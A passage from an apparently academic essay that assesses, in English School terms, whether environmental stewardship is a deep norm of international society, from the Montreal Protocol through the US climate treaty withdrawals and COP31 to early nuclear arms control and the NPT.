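The most successful environmental regime began with a paper in *Nature* in June 1974. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, asked what became of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators. CFCs hardly react with anything in the lower atmosphere, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂), and a loose oxygen atom then frees the chlorine to react again (ClO + O → Cl + O₂), so one chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The ozone layer screens out ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops.

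By the early 1980s, before anyone had observed a loss of ozone, the United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway had restricted CFC sprays. UNEP brought governments together to negotiate, and in March 1985 they adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. It obliged parties to cooperate on research and take "appropriate measures", but set no limits on CFCs because the European Community and the countries that had already banned sprays could not agree on any. Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third.

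In September 1987, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and halve it by 1998. Developing countries that used very little could wait ten years to comply. Parties also had to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the Protocol, so a country could not profit by staying out and supplying those that joined.

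China and India still had not joined because they wanted refrigerators and did not see why they should pay for more expensive chemicals. In London in 1990, the parties set up a fund for developing countries' extra costs, with $160 million for three years and $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The London meeting also turned the 50% cut into a complete phase-out. When Timor-Leste ratified in September 2009, the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol became the first treaties in UN history that every member state had joined.

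Several things made this easier than most environmental problems. A small number of companies made CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, publicly backed international limits in 1986. Substitutes were within reach. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency put the Protocol's cost to the United States at $21 billion and its long-run benefit, mostly from avoided cancer deaths, at about $3.6 trillion. The United States would still have gained about $1.4 trillion if no other country had cut CFCs. Parties could also add newly recognised ozone-depleting chemicals by amendment, which Laurens considers instrumental to the Protocol's success.

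Figures like the EPA's give a government enough reason to act without a norm. The trade restrictions and the fund gave other governments material reasons too, so universal ratification is weaker evidence of a shared conviction than it seems. Better evidence comes from before 1985, when governments banned products and accepted a duty to protect the ozone layer because of a chemical hypothesis, though no one could point to any damage. They probably would not have done this in 1950.

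### The bargain at Rio

Stockholm had left open who should pay. The ozone fund was one answer, and the general answer developed through two phrases, "sustainable development" and "common but differentiated responsibilities".

In 1983 the UN General Assembly asked for a commission on environment and development, which the Norwegian politician Gro Harlem Brundtland led. Its 1987 report, *Our Common Future*, defined sustainable development as meeting present needs without leaving future generations unable to meet theirs. It gave priority to the needs of the poor and called for faster growth in developing countries. Poor countries could accept the environmental duty in this form because it no longer competed with their main purpose, development. The Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy institute, also attributes this acceptance to a partial easing of North–South divisions during the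 1980s.

In June 1991 ministers from 41 developing countries met in Beijing and declared that rich countries bore the main responsibility for environmental damage and should lead in repairing it. Principle 7 of the Rio Declaration of June 1992 adopted a version of this, recognising that states have contributed differently to the damage and therefore have "common but differentiated responsibilities". Every state shared the duty, but what it required could vary from state to state. The climate convention that over 150 governments signed at Rio applied this idea by listing industrial countries that were to aim at returning their emissions to 1990 levels, while all parties had to report on their emissions and adopt climate programmes.

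Rich and poor governments interpreted the principle differently. Developing countries took it as an admission of historical guilt. The United States stated in writing that it accepted only a special leadership role, based on its wealth and expertise, and no new legal obligation. Agenda 21, the action plan adopted at Rio, was also underfunded. The conference secretariat had estimated that it would need about $125 billion a year in aid to developing countries, and donors never came close to that.

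*The Globalisation of Environmental Stewardship* describes the Global South as both adopting and redefining global environmental responsibilities. Some environmental lawyers saw the redefinition as a loss because it turned a duty to protect nature into a duty to balance nature against growth. But it is hard to see how the norm could have become universal without it. At Stockholm, governments had disputed whether environmental protection was a luxury for rich countries. At Rio they argued about money, forests and blame, but nobody denied the duty. This is the best support for Falkner's claim that the norm was universal by 1992.

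### Diplomacy and international law

Diplomacy and international law adopted the new norm more easily than the other older institutions did. Diplomats traditionally went home after negotiating a treaty, but environmental treaties created conferences of the parties, which meet regularly for as long as the treaty lasts and have permanent secretariats and scientific advisers. Olivier and Morin count at least 383 environmental treaties with such a body. Campaigners and scientists attend as observers, so members of world society now have a regular place in diplomacy, which was once limited to ambassadors.

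Taking part in environmental negotiations has become an obligation in itself. In E-International Relations' *Interview* (2021), Falkner says that states feel obliged to join but less obliged to carry out what they agree. He calls environmental multilateralism "more a procedural than substantive norm". A government that refused to attend climate conferences would have to explain itself, while one that missed its target could expect little more than criticism.

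International law also changed in substance. Principle 21 of the Stockholm Declaration, on harm to other states and to areas beyond any state, appeared in a non-binding text. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice called the same obligation part of "the corpus of international law relating to the environment". Brazil had kept a duty to inform neighbours about harmful projects out of the Stockholm Declaration, but the Rio Declaration included one in 1992. Impact assessment began in American domestic law and became a duty between states in forty years. In 2010, in a case between Argentina and Uruguay over a pulp mill on their shared river, the court held that general international law requires an assessment where an industrial project risks significant harm across a border.

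### Sovereignty and territory

Governments conceded less on sovereignty. In the 1972 Stockholm Declaration, they affirmed a right to exploit their own resources under their own environmental policies. The 1992 Rio Declaration repeated the sentence but changed "environmental policies" to "environmental and developmental policies", which widened the right. Rich countries had hoped for a binding forest convention at Rio, but Malaysia, India and others regarded forests as national property, and the conference produced only a non-binding statement of principles.

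States had a similar argument over the atmosphere. In 1988 Malta proposed that the UN declare the climate the common heritage of mankind, a phrase states had already applied to the deep seabed, where it meant that no one could own the minerals. The General Assembly settled on "common concern". A common concern gives other states a legitimate reason to ask what a government is doing inside its borders, but no share of ownership.

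When fires spread in the Amazon in August 2019, President Emmanuel Macron of France called them an international crisis. Jair Bolsonaro, Brazil's president, accused him of a colonial mentality, and told the UN General Assembly in September that it was a fallacy to call the Amazon the heritage of mankind. In the same speech he said his government was solemnly committed to protecting the environment, and he had already sent soldiers to fight the fires. He objected to foreign interference in Brazil's territory, but did not claim that Brazil could burn its forest as it pleased.

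The design of the Paris Agreement is the clearest compromise between sovereignty and the stewardship norm. Its predecessor, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, set binding emission targets for industrial countries and none for developing ones. Five months before Kyoto, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that bound the United States without new commitments from developing countries, and the United States never ratified the Protocol. By 2009, few governments supported a treaty with centrally negotiated targets for every large emitter.

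Under the Paris Agreement, which states adopted in December 2015, each country writes its own target, called a nationally determined contribution. The agreement works in a cycle:

1. Every country must submit a target and replace it every five years. Each new target is meant to go beyond the last and to reflect the country's highest possible ambition.
2. Every country must report its emissions and its progress, and experts review the reports.
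3. Every five years the parties take stock of whether their combined efforts are enough to hold warming well below 2°C, and to pursue a limit of 1.5°C.
4. Governments are supposed to use the result when they set their next targets.

The procedure is binding, but countries have no legal duty to meet their targets. The agreement requires the committee that oversees compliance to be non-punitive. In the last hours of the conference, American lawyers noticed the word "shall" in a sentence about rich countries setting economy-wide targets. It would have created a legal duty, which the administration probably could not have accepted without the Senate's approval. The secretariat announced that the word was an error and changed it to "should", and the conference adopted the text.

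Sovereignty shaped the norm here, since no outside body can tell a state what its target should be. But the norm also reached further into states than it had before. More than 180 countries had submitted a target by the end of the conference, including many that had owed no cuts under Kyoto. In 1972 a government's energy policy was its own affair, but now the government had to explain it to others regularly. The International Court of Justice went further in a July 2025 advisory opinion, holding that states have limited discretion in choosing their targets. Advisory opinions are not binding, so it is too early to count this as a change in sovereignty.

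### Trade and development

*Environmental Stewardship between Consolidation and Contestation* (Falkner, 2021) describes how states added green norms to other areas of policy, especially economic policy, and how contested each step was. A dispute over shrimp is a good example.

Shrimp trawlers drown sea turtles. A simple grid with a flap, sewn into the net, lets most turtles escape. From 1989, American law banned shrimp imports from countries that did not protect turtles in a comparable way. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules generally forbid import bans. There was little reason to expect the ban to survive, because in 1991 a trade panel had found against a similar American ban on tuna, imposed to protect dolphins.

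The trade rules allow an exception for measures to conserve "exhaustible natural resources", a phrase governments wrote in 1947. The complainants argued that it meant minerals, since animals reproduce. In October 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that it also covered turtles. Its members reasoned that they had to read the words in light of present-day concern for the environment, and pointed out that the 1994 agreement founding the WTO named sustainable development as an objective.

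The United States lost the case anyway, because it had applied the law unfairly. It had negotiated a turtle agreement with countries in the Americas and given Caribbean countries three years to adapt, while the Asian countries got four months and no serious negotiations. It then revised its procedures and offered to negotiate. Malaysia complained again, and in 2001 the Appellate Body ruled for the United States.

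A state may now restrict trade to protect animals outside its own territory, which the market norm had seemed to rule out, but it must first negotiate with its trading partners and must treat them alike. The market norm has also adjusted in trade agreements. The Earth System Governance network's *ESG Data Directory* (2025) lists a database that identifies nearly 300 kinds of environmental provision in 775 trade agreements. *Strengthening Multilateral Environmental Governance through Bilateral Trade Deals* (Morin and Bialais 2018) found that trade agreements increasingly cite environmental treaties, sometimes requiring the parties to implement them.

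Environmental stewardship changed developmentalism, Falkner's term for the principle that states may and should pursue economic development, less than it changed the market. The Rio Declaration affirms a right to development and adds that states must fulfil it with the needs of future generations in mind. Since then, governments have usually had to present dams, mines and power stations as sustainable, but they have seldom had to cancel those that were not. Environmental agreements also had to include money, technology and longer deadlines for poorer countries, so the stewardship norm probably changed more than developmentalism did.

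### War, the balance of power and nationalism

In *Conclusions*, the last chapter of his book, Falkner (2021) discusses how the norm interacted with diplomacy, international law, sovereignty, territoriality, great power management, the market and developmentalism. He finds that it had little or no effect on war, the balance of power and nationalism, and little on great power management. Of the five institutions that Hedley Bull named, then, the norm changed diplomacy and international law but left war, the balance of power and great power management much as they were.

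The norm has not changed what these institutions require or permit. States do not judge the right to go to war, the need to balance a rising power or a nation's claim to its own state any differently because they have accepted a duty towards nature. The institutions still affect the environment, since wars destroy forests and rivalry between powers can wreck a climate conference.

There are minor exceptions, mostly in the conduct of war. A 1977 convention prohibits states from manipulating the environment as a weapon, and a protocol added to the Geneva Conventions that year prohibits methods of warfare that cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to nature. After Iraqi troops set fire to Kuwait's oil wells in 1991, the Security Council held Iraq liable for the environmental damage, and a UN commission awarded about $5 billion for it. These rules protect nature during war, as older rules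 protect hospitals. But no government has fought a war to stop another from polluting and expected others to accept that reason as lawful.

There are two possible explanations for how little changed. One is that the norm rarely required anything of these institutions. A country can ban CFCs, found an environment ministry and protect its wetlands without shrinking its armed forces, so generals had no reason to object. The other is that when the norm did affect security, governments put security first. At Kyoto, on American insistence, the parties agreed to leave emissions from multilateral military operations under the UN Charter out of national totals. This suggests governments would have resisted harder if the norm had threatened their armed forces more directly, though one exemption is weak evidence.

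On either explanation, if Falkner is right, environmental stewardship became a basic norm without changing how states compete for power and security. Using it as a precedent for a norm that would have to constrain military competition therefore goes beyond the evidence.

Nationalism differs slightly because the norm often worked through it. Citizens campaigned for their own country's rivers and forests, and Bolsonaro insisted that the Amazon belonged to Brazil. The norm gave some countries a reason for national pride and others a grievance against foreigners, but it did not weaken the idea that political authority belongs to nations.

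### Great powers and the climate

*Great powers, climate change, and global environmental responsibilities* (2022), edited by Falkner and Buzan, is about great power management. A state is a great power partly because of its material strength and partly because others recognise it as one. The permanent members of the Security Council, for instance, have a special right, the veto, and a special duty to look after international peace.

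Falkner explained the volume's argument in LSE's *What is the role of great powers in the international politics* (2022). Positive environmental power is the capacity to lead negotiations and bring about solutions. Negative environmental power is the capacity to do damage, through high emissions or control over large forests. It amounts to a veto, because no agreement can work without the countries that cause most of the harm. As the European Union's emissions fall, it has less to bargain with and increasingly asks others to act. The United States and China have the most power of both kinds.

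The Copenhagen climate conference of 2009 came close to great power management. The European Union and some developing countries wanted binding targets, and the talks were near collapse when Barack Obama agreed on a voluntary accord with the leaders of Brazil, South Africa, India and China. Falkner credits the deal with saving the conference and preparing the way for Paris. But governments that were not in the room were furious, and the conference would only "take note" of the accord. The great powers could make a deal, but other states did not recognise their right to make it for everyone. Before Paris, the United States and China reached an understanding and then took it to the full conference, where the other states accepted the result.

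Falkner therefore sees informal deals among a few large states, but no formal system of great power management. Some states have special duties, but these depend on whether a state belongs to the North or the South, not on how powerful it is. The 1992 climate convention put Iceland on its list of industrial countries but not China, which stayed off the list even after it became the world's largest emitter. The environmental powers also receive no special rights in exchange for extra duties. Falkner applies Bull's phrase "great irresponsibles" to them.

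He also argues that the institution has not changed because states do not yet see environmental problems as threats to international order, as they do military ones. He thinks that could change if climate change comes to look like a danger to security, and that the Security Council might then take a larger role. In December 2021, 12 of the Council's 15 members voted for a resolution that would have made climate change a regular part of its work on preventing conflict, but Russia vetoed it. India also voted against it, and China abstained.

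## Does a norm count as deep if the environment worsens and a great power leaves?

Falkner dates the universal recognition of environmental stewardship to 1992. Since then, annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have grown by roughly 70%. The United States, the first industrial country to ratify the climate convention signed at Rio, has given notice that it will withdraw. If the environment keeps deteriorating, governments may be supporting the norm only in words. A great power's withdrawal may also mean that the norm is not basic to international society.

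### The state of the environment

The Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that fossil fuels will release about 38.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2026, 0.4% less than in 2025. It attributes the fall partly to solar and wind power and partly to the energy shock from the Iran conflict, so it does not treat the fall as a lasting peak. It still expects total carbon dioxide emissions, including those from land use, to rise from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes, because peat fires and forest damage in South-East Asia will more than offset the fall. The total grew by 0.3% a year over the past decade, compared with 1.7% a year in the decade before.

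Deforestation has also slowed but not stopped. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization estimated in 2025 that the world was clearing 10.9 million hectares of forest a year, down from 17.6 million in the 1990s. Wildlife has done worse. WWF's Living Planet Index, which covers about 35,000 vertebrate populations, fell by 73% between 1970 and 2020. That figure is the average change across the populations, not the share of animals lost.

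The slower growth in emissions is weak evidence for the norm, because governments have other reasons to build clean energy. China accounts for half of the emissions that renewable power and electric vehicles now avoid worldwide, but it also makes most of the world's solar panels and batteries and profits from selling them.

A better measure of lip service is the gap between what governments promise and what their policies would achieve, which UNEP estimates each year. Its 2026 report, as summarised in the Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), projects warming by 2100 of 2.8°C under current policies and 2.6°C if countries fully carry out their national pledges and then make similar efforts. So governments' policies come fairly close to their pledges, and the bigger problem is that the pledges are weak. In the report's path with the smallest overshoot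 of 1.5°C, emissions fall 45% from their 2025 level by 2035, whereas the pledges would cut them by 11% to 15%.

If countries also met their long-term net-zero targets, warming would be held to about 2.1°C. Most of the lip service is probably in these targets, which fall due long after the politicians who set them have left office.

### Falkner's reply

In the introduction to his book, Falkner acknowledges that international society has failed to curb problems including climate change, extinction, the loss of tropical forests and plastic waste. He writes that, measured against the scale of the crisis, it would seem "the wrong place to look for a global environmental rescue". But he argues that states came to accept environmental protection as part of their legitimate purpose, and that this commitment strengthened over time, although they acted on it unevenly.

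He separates the norm into a stable core and a changeable periphery. The core is an awareness that human activity threatens the planet and an ethic of care that makes states responsible for acting on that threat. People who share this core still disagree about whether nature matters for its own sake or for ours, and about whether protecting it requires radical change. On this view, a dispute over emission targets is evidence that both sides accept the core.

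Other primary institutions have survived bad behaviour too. Friedner Parrat counts trusteeship as one even though some colonial powers only professed to follow it, and few people concluded from Russia's invasion of Ukraine that sovereignty had stopped being an institution. But the comparison with sovereignty makes the environmental norm look stronger than it is. Invasions are exceptions, since most states respect their neighbours' borders most of the time, whereas almost every large economy falls short on climate.

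Falkner made a more damaging concession in his 2021 interview with E-International Relations. He called the change in norms slow and shallow, and said his argument was "heavily qualified" by the fact that states break their environmental obligations without facing serious sanctions. A state that violates the norm meets disapproval, but other states do not question its right to belong to international society. A primary institution is supposed to help define both who the members are and what they may legitimately do, so Falkner seems to be admitting that stewardship does only the second.

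The UN General Assembly refused to seat South Africa's delegation from 1974 until the end of white minority rule because of apartheid, so racial equality had become a condition of full participation in international society. No government has lost its seat over environmental damage. But Russia kept its UN seat after invading Ukraine, so a test based on membership would also disqualify sovereignty as a deep norm. It is fairer to say that stewardship shapes what counts as legitimate conduct but does not determine which states can participate fully.

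### What would count against the claim

Falkner's reply has value only if some evidence could still show that environmental stewardship is not a deep norm. If no amount of environmental damage would show this, it is fair to ask what would.

In Friedner Parrat's account, an institution declines when enough states act against it or stop defending it. This suggests that the clearest sign of decline in stewardship would be governments saying openly that damage to the global environment is no concern of theirs. Another sign would be governments no longer criticising those that leave environmental treaties, or starting to leave as well. A third would be governments closing their environment ministries and repealing their environmental laws without even claiming to protect nature some other way.

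Poor results would matter indirectly. If emissions kept growing for decades in countries that could afford to cut them, it would become hard to believe that the norm had changed how states behave, which is the third part of the four-part test.

### The American withdrawals

The United States now shows some of these signs. It has left the Paris Agreement twice and is withdrawing from the agreement's parent treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change.

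| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 November 2019 | The United States notifies the UN that it will leave the Paris Agreement |
| 4 November 2020 | The first exit takes effect |
| 20 January 2021 | President Biden signs the instrument to rejoin, which takes effect on 19 February |
| 27 January 2025 | The second Trump administration notifies the UN that it will leave again |
| 27 January 2026 | The second exit takes effect |
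| 27 February 2026 | The United States notifies the UN that it will leave the climate convention |
| 27 February 2027 | The exit from the convention is due to take effect |

The United Nations' formal notice to the other Paris parties, *United States of America* (2025), confirms the dates of the second exit. Both treaties allow a country to leave on a year's notice once it has been a party for three years, so the United States broke no rule by leaving.

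At first it was less clear whether the United States was leaving the convention. On 7 January 2026 Trump signed a memorandum directing withdrawal from 66 organisations and treaties, including the convention and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, according to WRI's *The United States Withdraws from the UNFCCC* (2026). But lawyers writing for Just Security, an online law journal, pointed out that the memorandum defined withdrawal from UN bodies as "ceasing participation in or funding to" them, which is not the same as leaving a treaty. The notice of 27 February, the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026), confirmed that the United States was leaving the convention. The country remains a party, with a party's obligations, until 27 February 2027.

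This exit from the climate convention will be harder to reverse than the others. Biden rejoined the Paris Agreement with a signature on his first day in office, but only parties to the convention can belong to the agreement, so a later president would have to rejoin the convention first. American lawyers disagree about whether the Senate's 1992 consent would still be enough or two thirds of the Senate would have to approve the convention again.

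The Paris Agreement and the convention are secondary institutions, so a state can leave them without rejecting the norm. The reasons the United States gave for leaving therefore matter more than the exits.

### Disputing how a norm applies, and rejecting it

The political scientists Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann distinguish two ways of contesting a norm. A government can accept the norm but dispute its application, arguing that it does not cover a particular case or that others should bear more of the burden. It can also dispute the norm's validity, denying that it should bind anyone. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann argue that disputes over application are normal and can strengthen a norm by clarifying it, while disputes over validity are more likely to weaken it.

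Trump justified the first exit mostly by objecting to how the norm was applied. In June 2017 he complained that the Paris Agreement restricted the United States while letting China build coal plants, and he offered to negotiate a fairer deal. In September 2020 he told the General Assembly that China dumped plastic in the oceans and overfished other countries' waters. He was using the norm against a rival, which would have made little sense if he had thought the environment was each state's own affair.

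The executive order behind the second exit is partly similar. It says the United States should play "a leadership role in global efforts to protect the environment" and offers the American record as a model for other countries. It also objects to sending taxpayers' money to countries that do not need or deserve it. *So long, Paris* (Schonhardt, 2026) reports that Trump has called the agreement a "rip off", which is also a complaint about its terms.

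But Trump has also called climate change a hoax, as Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century* notes. Strictly, this denies a fact rather than the duty to protect the environment. In practice, it removes climate from the norm's reach, since no evidence that other governments accept would reopen the question.

The reason for leaving the convention goes further. The withdrawal followed from a February 2025 order telling the secretary of state to find treaties "contrary to the interests of the United States", according to Scientific American. A state that calls an agreement unfair still accepts a standard of fairness that others can argue about, but if it says only that a duty does not serve its interests, it offers no exception they could examine and could drop any duty for the same reason. In March 2025 an American delegate also told the General Assembly that the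 United States "rejects and denounces" the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. That is a dispute over validity, though the goals cover poverty, health and much else besides nature.

The administration's actions are similarly mixed. The list of 66 bodies included two that work on biodiversity. In February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which was the basis for federal limits on those gases. But the United States stayed in the Montreal Protocol on ozone, and the agency still regulates air and water pollution.

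On the whole, the United States has moved from disputing how the norm applies to climate change towards rejecting any climate duty, while still claiming to protect the environment in general. This is a serious setback for the norm because climate change is now its most important application, but the United States has not rejected everything states accepted at Stockholm.

### What other states did

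During the year between the American notice and the second exit, no other government left the Paris Agreement. The United States is also the only country ever to announce that it wants to leave the convention, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean for climate*. Simon Stiell, the head of the UN climate secretariat, said in January 2026 that all other nations were "stepping forward together" (UN Climate Change's *Step back from climate cooperation will hurt U.S. economy* (2026)), but he was defending his own organisation, and the negotiations of 2025 and 2026 do not support his claim.

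The International Court of Justice gave the norm its strongest legal support in these years. Law students in the Pacific islands proposed asking the Court for an opinion, and Vanuatu took the idea to the General Assembly, which made the request in March 2023 without a vote. During the hearings, the United States, Saudi Arabia and other governments argued that the climate treaties already set out everything states owe one another on climate change. All fifteen judges disagreed in the opinion of 23 July 2025. They held that general international law also requires states to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that this duty binds states that are not parties to the treaties. A government may breach the duty by failing to control fossil fuel production, for instance by granting licences or subsidies.

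In the Court's view, a state cannot end its environmental responsibility by leaving a treaty, so the United States will still owe this duty after February 2027. The duty would be difficult to enforce, because the opinion is not binding and the United States stopped accepting the Court's general jurisdiction in 1986.

States also extended the norm to new areas. A treaty to protect marine life on the high seas, adopted in 2023, entered into force on 17 January 2026, ten days before the second American exit. It allows the parties to create protected areas in waters that belong to no state and requires environmental assessments of planned activities there. The Stockholm Declaration had made states responsible for not damaging such areas, but no global treaty had provided a general way to protect their wildlife. China joined the treaty, while the United States had signed but not ratified it.

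Other negotiations went badly. In August 2025 the plastics talks in Geneva collapsed, mainly because oil producers rejected limits on making plastic, which the United States also opposed. In October 2025 governments were due to adopt a charge on the greenhouse gas emissions of large ships, which they had approved in April by 63 votes to 16. The United States threatened supporters with tariffs, visa restrictions and port fees, and the meeting voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. The shipping vote is more worrying for Falkner's account than the withdrawals. A state that leaves a treaty gives up its own duty, but here the United States also threatened to punish others for carrying out theirs, and enough governments gave way to delay the charge.

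### The Antalya conference

The latest test was COP31, the UN climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. It was the longest such conference ever held and the first since 2009 to end without an overall agreement. The Turkish and Australian presidency had proposed an "Antalya pact" that contained no clear reference to curbing fossil fuels. The EU, the UK and several countries vulnerable to climate change rejected it in the final hours (Carbon Brief, *COP31*, 2026).

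The parties blame one another for the result. European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, says that more than 130 parties refused a text that left out the move away from fossil fuels, while Saudi Arabia, other oil exporters and Russia blocked any mention of it. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), written for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, says that many of those countries would have accepted the pact despite its weakness on finance, and that the EU wrecked it by threatening to walk out. In Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*, sources in the Turkish presidency say that the Saudis had accepted a reference to fossil fuels based on earlier decisions, and that the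 EU then raised objections over trade.

On all these accounts, governments were arguing about fossil fuels, money and trade. The EU and its allies rejected an agreement because it asked too little, which suggests they thought the commitment was worth defending. Delegates from 196 countries attended, and the parties still adopted 46 decisions, according to Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B*. They agreed to move a climate adaptation fund fully under the Paris Agreement and to build, in stages, a mechanism to support workers whose jobs depend on fossil fuels.

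But governments at Antalya could not agree on their programme for cutting emissions faster or on guidance for national targets, and postponed both to the 2027 conference in Addis Ababa. They also postponed a decision on how to make decisions, although the need for consensus had allowed a minority to block the text. They agreed most easily on procedures and funds, and least on whether to burn less coal, oil and gas. This outcome closely fits Falkner's 2021 description of the norm as more procedural than substantive.

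Around 80 countries signed a voluntary pledge there to meet 35% of final energy demand with electricity by 2035, and a growing group supports national plans for moving away from fossil fuels. Such pledges let willing governments act without waiting for others to agree, but they are not binding.

### From "emerging" to "universally accepted"

English School claims about stewardship grew stronger while the environment got worse. Buzan included it in his list of institutions in 2004, but in 2012 Falkner wrote only that a primary institution of environmental responsibility "is emerging". In an article published online in 2017 and in print in 2019, Falkner and Buzan concluded that stewardship was "likely to be a durable institution". The abstract of Falkner's 2021 book calls it a "universally accepted fundamental norm".

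New events explain part of this. States adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, and the first American exit lasted only 107 days. But the book rests mainly on Stockholm and Rio, which took place long before 2012, so the standard seems to have changed too. The 2012 article examined how far environmental responsibility had come into tension with sovereignty, international law and the market, and these tensions were unresolved. The book examines when states accepted the norm, which comes earlier than resolving those tensions and is easier to show.

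Falkner is more cautious in the book's text than in its abstract. He writes that environmentalism's rise "suggests the beginning of a transformation in international legitimacy". This is easier to defend in 2026 than "universally accepted", to which a critic could reply that the world's second-largest emitter no longer accepts a duty to protect the climate. "Widely accepted and shallowly held" would fit both the record of compliance and Falkner's interview.

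### Buzan on a divided world

Buzan has since turned from the norm's history to the conditions for acting on it, arguing in *We Will Need to Be Lucky* (2026) that the climate crisis is peaking just as the Western-led world order breaks down. He calls the order replacing it deep pluralism, in which wealth, power and cultural authority are spread among several centres, and none of them wants to run the world or let another do so. The danger is that nobody manages shared problems. Buzan also considers it close to random whether competent and public-spirited people reach power, because countries choose their leaders in such varied ways, and the present rivalry favours those who put their own country first.

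Buzan thinks deep pluralism could lead to a war between great powers, to a long contest like today's, which he calls a Second Cold War, or to a consensual order in which a concert of powers handles shared threats. Climate change could likewise overwhelm civilisation, sharpen conflict or push states to cooperate. If states move towards conflict, they retreat into what he calls bastion strategies. They try to become self-reliant in technology, production, strategic resources and finance, and where they cannot, they depend on friends, allies and neighbours. One state might try to cool the planet alone by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, and harm others.

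Buzan's hopeful path depends on luck, because warming would have to get steadily worse, without reaching a catastrophic tipping point, until bastion strategies were plainly futile and people came to see humankind as the planet's custodian, with duties to future generations. They could keep their national and cultural identities, but Buzan still calls this an unprecedented change of mind. He hopes for long-term stewardship by the whole species, which is much more demanding than the duty of governments that Falkner traces to 1972.

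Falkner had described two similar possibilities in 2021, saying that a worsening climate could either unite states or set them fighting over scarce resources. He thought that even a world of more separate states need not be disastrous if the leading ones acted on behalf of international society. Buzan's description of the great powers in 2026 gives little reason to expect that they will.

Buzan cites two historical precedents for a change of mind. The First World War turned some countries against war, and nuclear weapons made all-out war irrational for great powers. The first is not encouraging, since a larger war followed within 21 years. The second is stronger, but nuclear weapons threatened immediate destruction for any leader who might start a war, while climate damage arrives slowly and falls hardest on people with little power. Buzan also says that AI, biotechnology and access to space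 encourage states to compete, whereas climate change calls for cooperation. But nuclear weapons, his best example of a threat that changed what great powers do, are also a dangerous technology.

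## Is there already a norm of stewardship over dangerous technology?

Governments have argued about who may hold nuclear weapons, and on what terms, since the first ones were built. On 9 August 1945, the day the United States bombed Nagasaki, President Harry Truman said on the radio that the atomic bomb was too dangerous for a lawless world, and that the countries with the secret must become "trustees of this new force". A trustee holds something for other people's benefit and answers to them for it. But nobody had appointed these countries as trustees, and the rest of the world could not dismiss them, so the promise resembled the promise of trusteeship that colonial powers had made in Africa.

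### What the norm would require

Stewardship of dangerous technology has no standard definition, and no treaty states it as a general duty, but the treaties on particular technologies suggest a definition. Under it, a state that holds a technology capable of mass harm, or lets people under its authority hold it, owes all other states and humanity the care needed to prevent that harm. The state must not use the technology to cause mass harm. It must also guard the technology against accident and theft, keep it from anyone who would neglect these duties, and tell other states enough for them to judge whether it is meeting them.

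A technology falls under the norm if a single use, accident or theft could kill many people across borders or cause irreversible damage. Cars kill more than a million people a year, but in separate crashes that each country can reduce through its own laws. A virus that escapes from one laboratory can reach every country.

The last stocks of smallpox virus are probably the clearest example of such a norm. After the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980, governments destroyed or handed over their samples until only two declared collections remained, now in Atlanta and in Koltsovo, Siberia. WHO teams inspect both laboratories, and research on the live virus needs WHO approval. The United States and Russia therefore hold the virus on terms that other governments helped to set.

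The World Health Assembly has in principle favoured destroying both collections but has repeatedly postponed doing so. Destruction would amount to a ban, which forbids everyone to have a thing, whereas stewardship assumes that somebody has it and regulates how they keep it. Stewardship also differs from ordinary product safety. A manufacturer owes its customers a product that works as promised, under the law of the country where it sells it, and can compensate them if it fails. Under a stewardship norm, states would owe care to foreigners who never bought or agreed to anything, and whom no payment could compensate after a catastrophe.

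### Nuclear technology

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented a plan to the UN for an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines to plants making bomb fuel. The United States would give up its bombs once the authority was working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first. A UN commission approved the plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it. In public, the American and Soviet governments both held that no state should keep the bomb, but they disagreed about who should take the first risk.

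In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an agency to spread civilian nuclear technology while discouraging its military use, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, an essay on lessons for regulating AI, the historian Röhrlich argues that Eisenhower also wanted to make nuclear technology respectable despite its dangers and to claim leadership of the field. She adds that governments negotiated the line between peaceful and dangerous uses, which the technology itself did not determine, and that most later crises over the spread of the bomb were disputes about where that line lay. Governments adopted the controls they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable.

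The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, rests on an unequal bargain. It recognises the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. All other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return they keep the right to civilian nuclear power, and Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and disarming. India refused to join, and an Indian minister later called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid".

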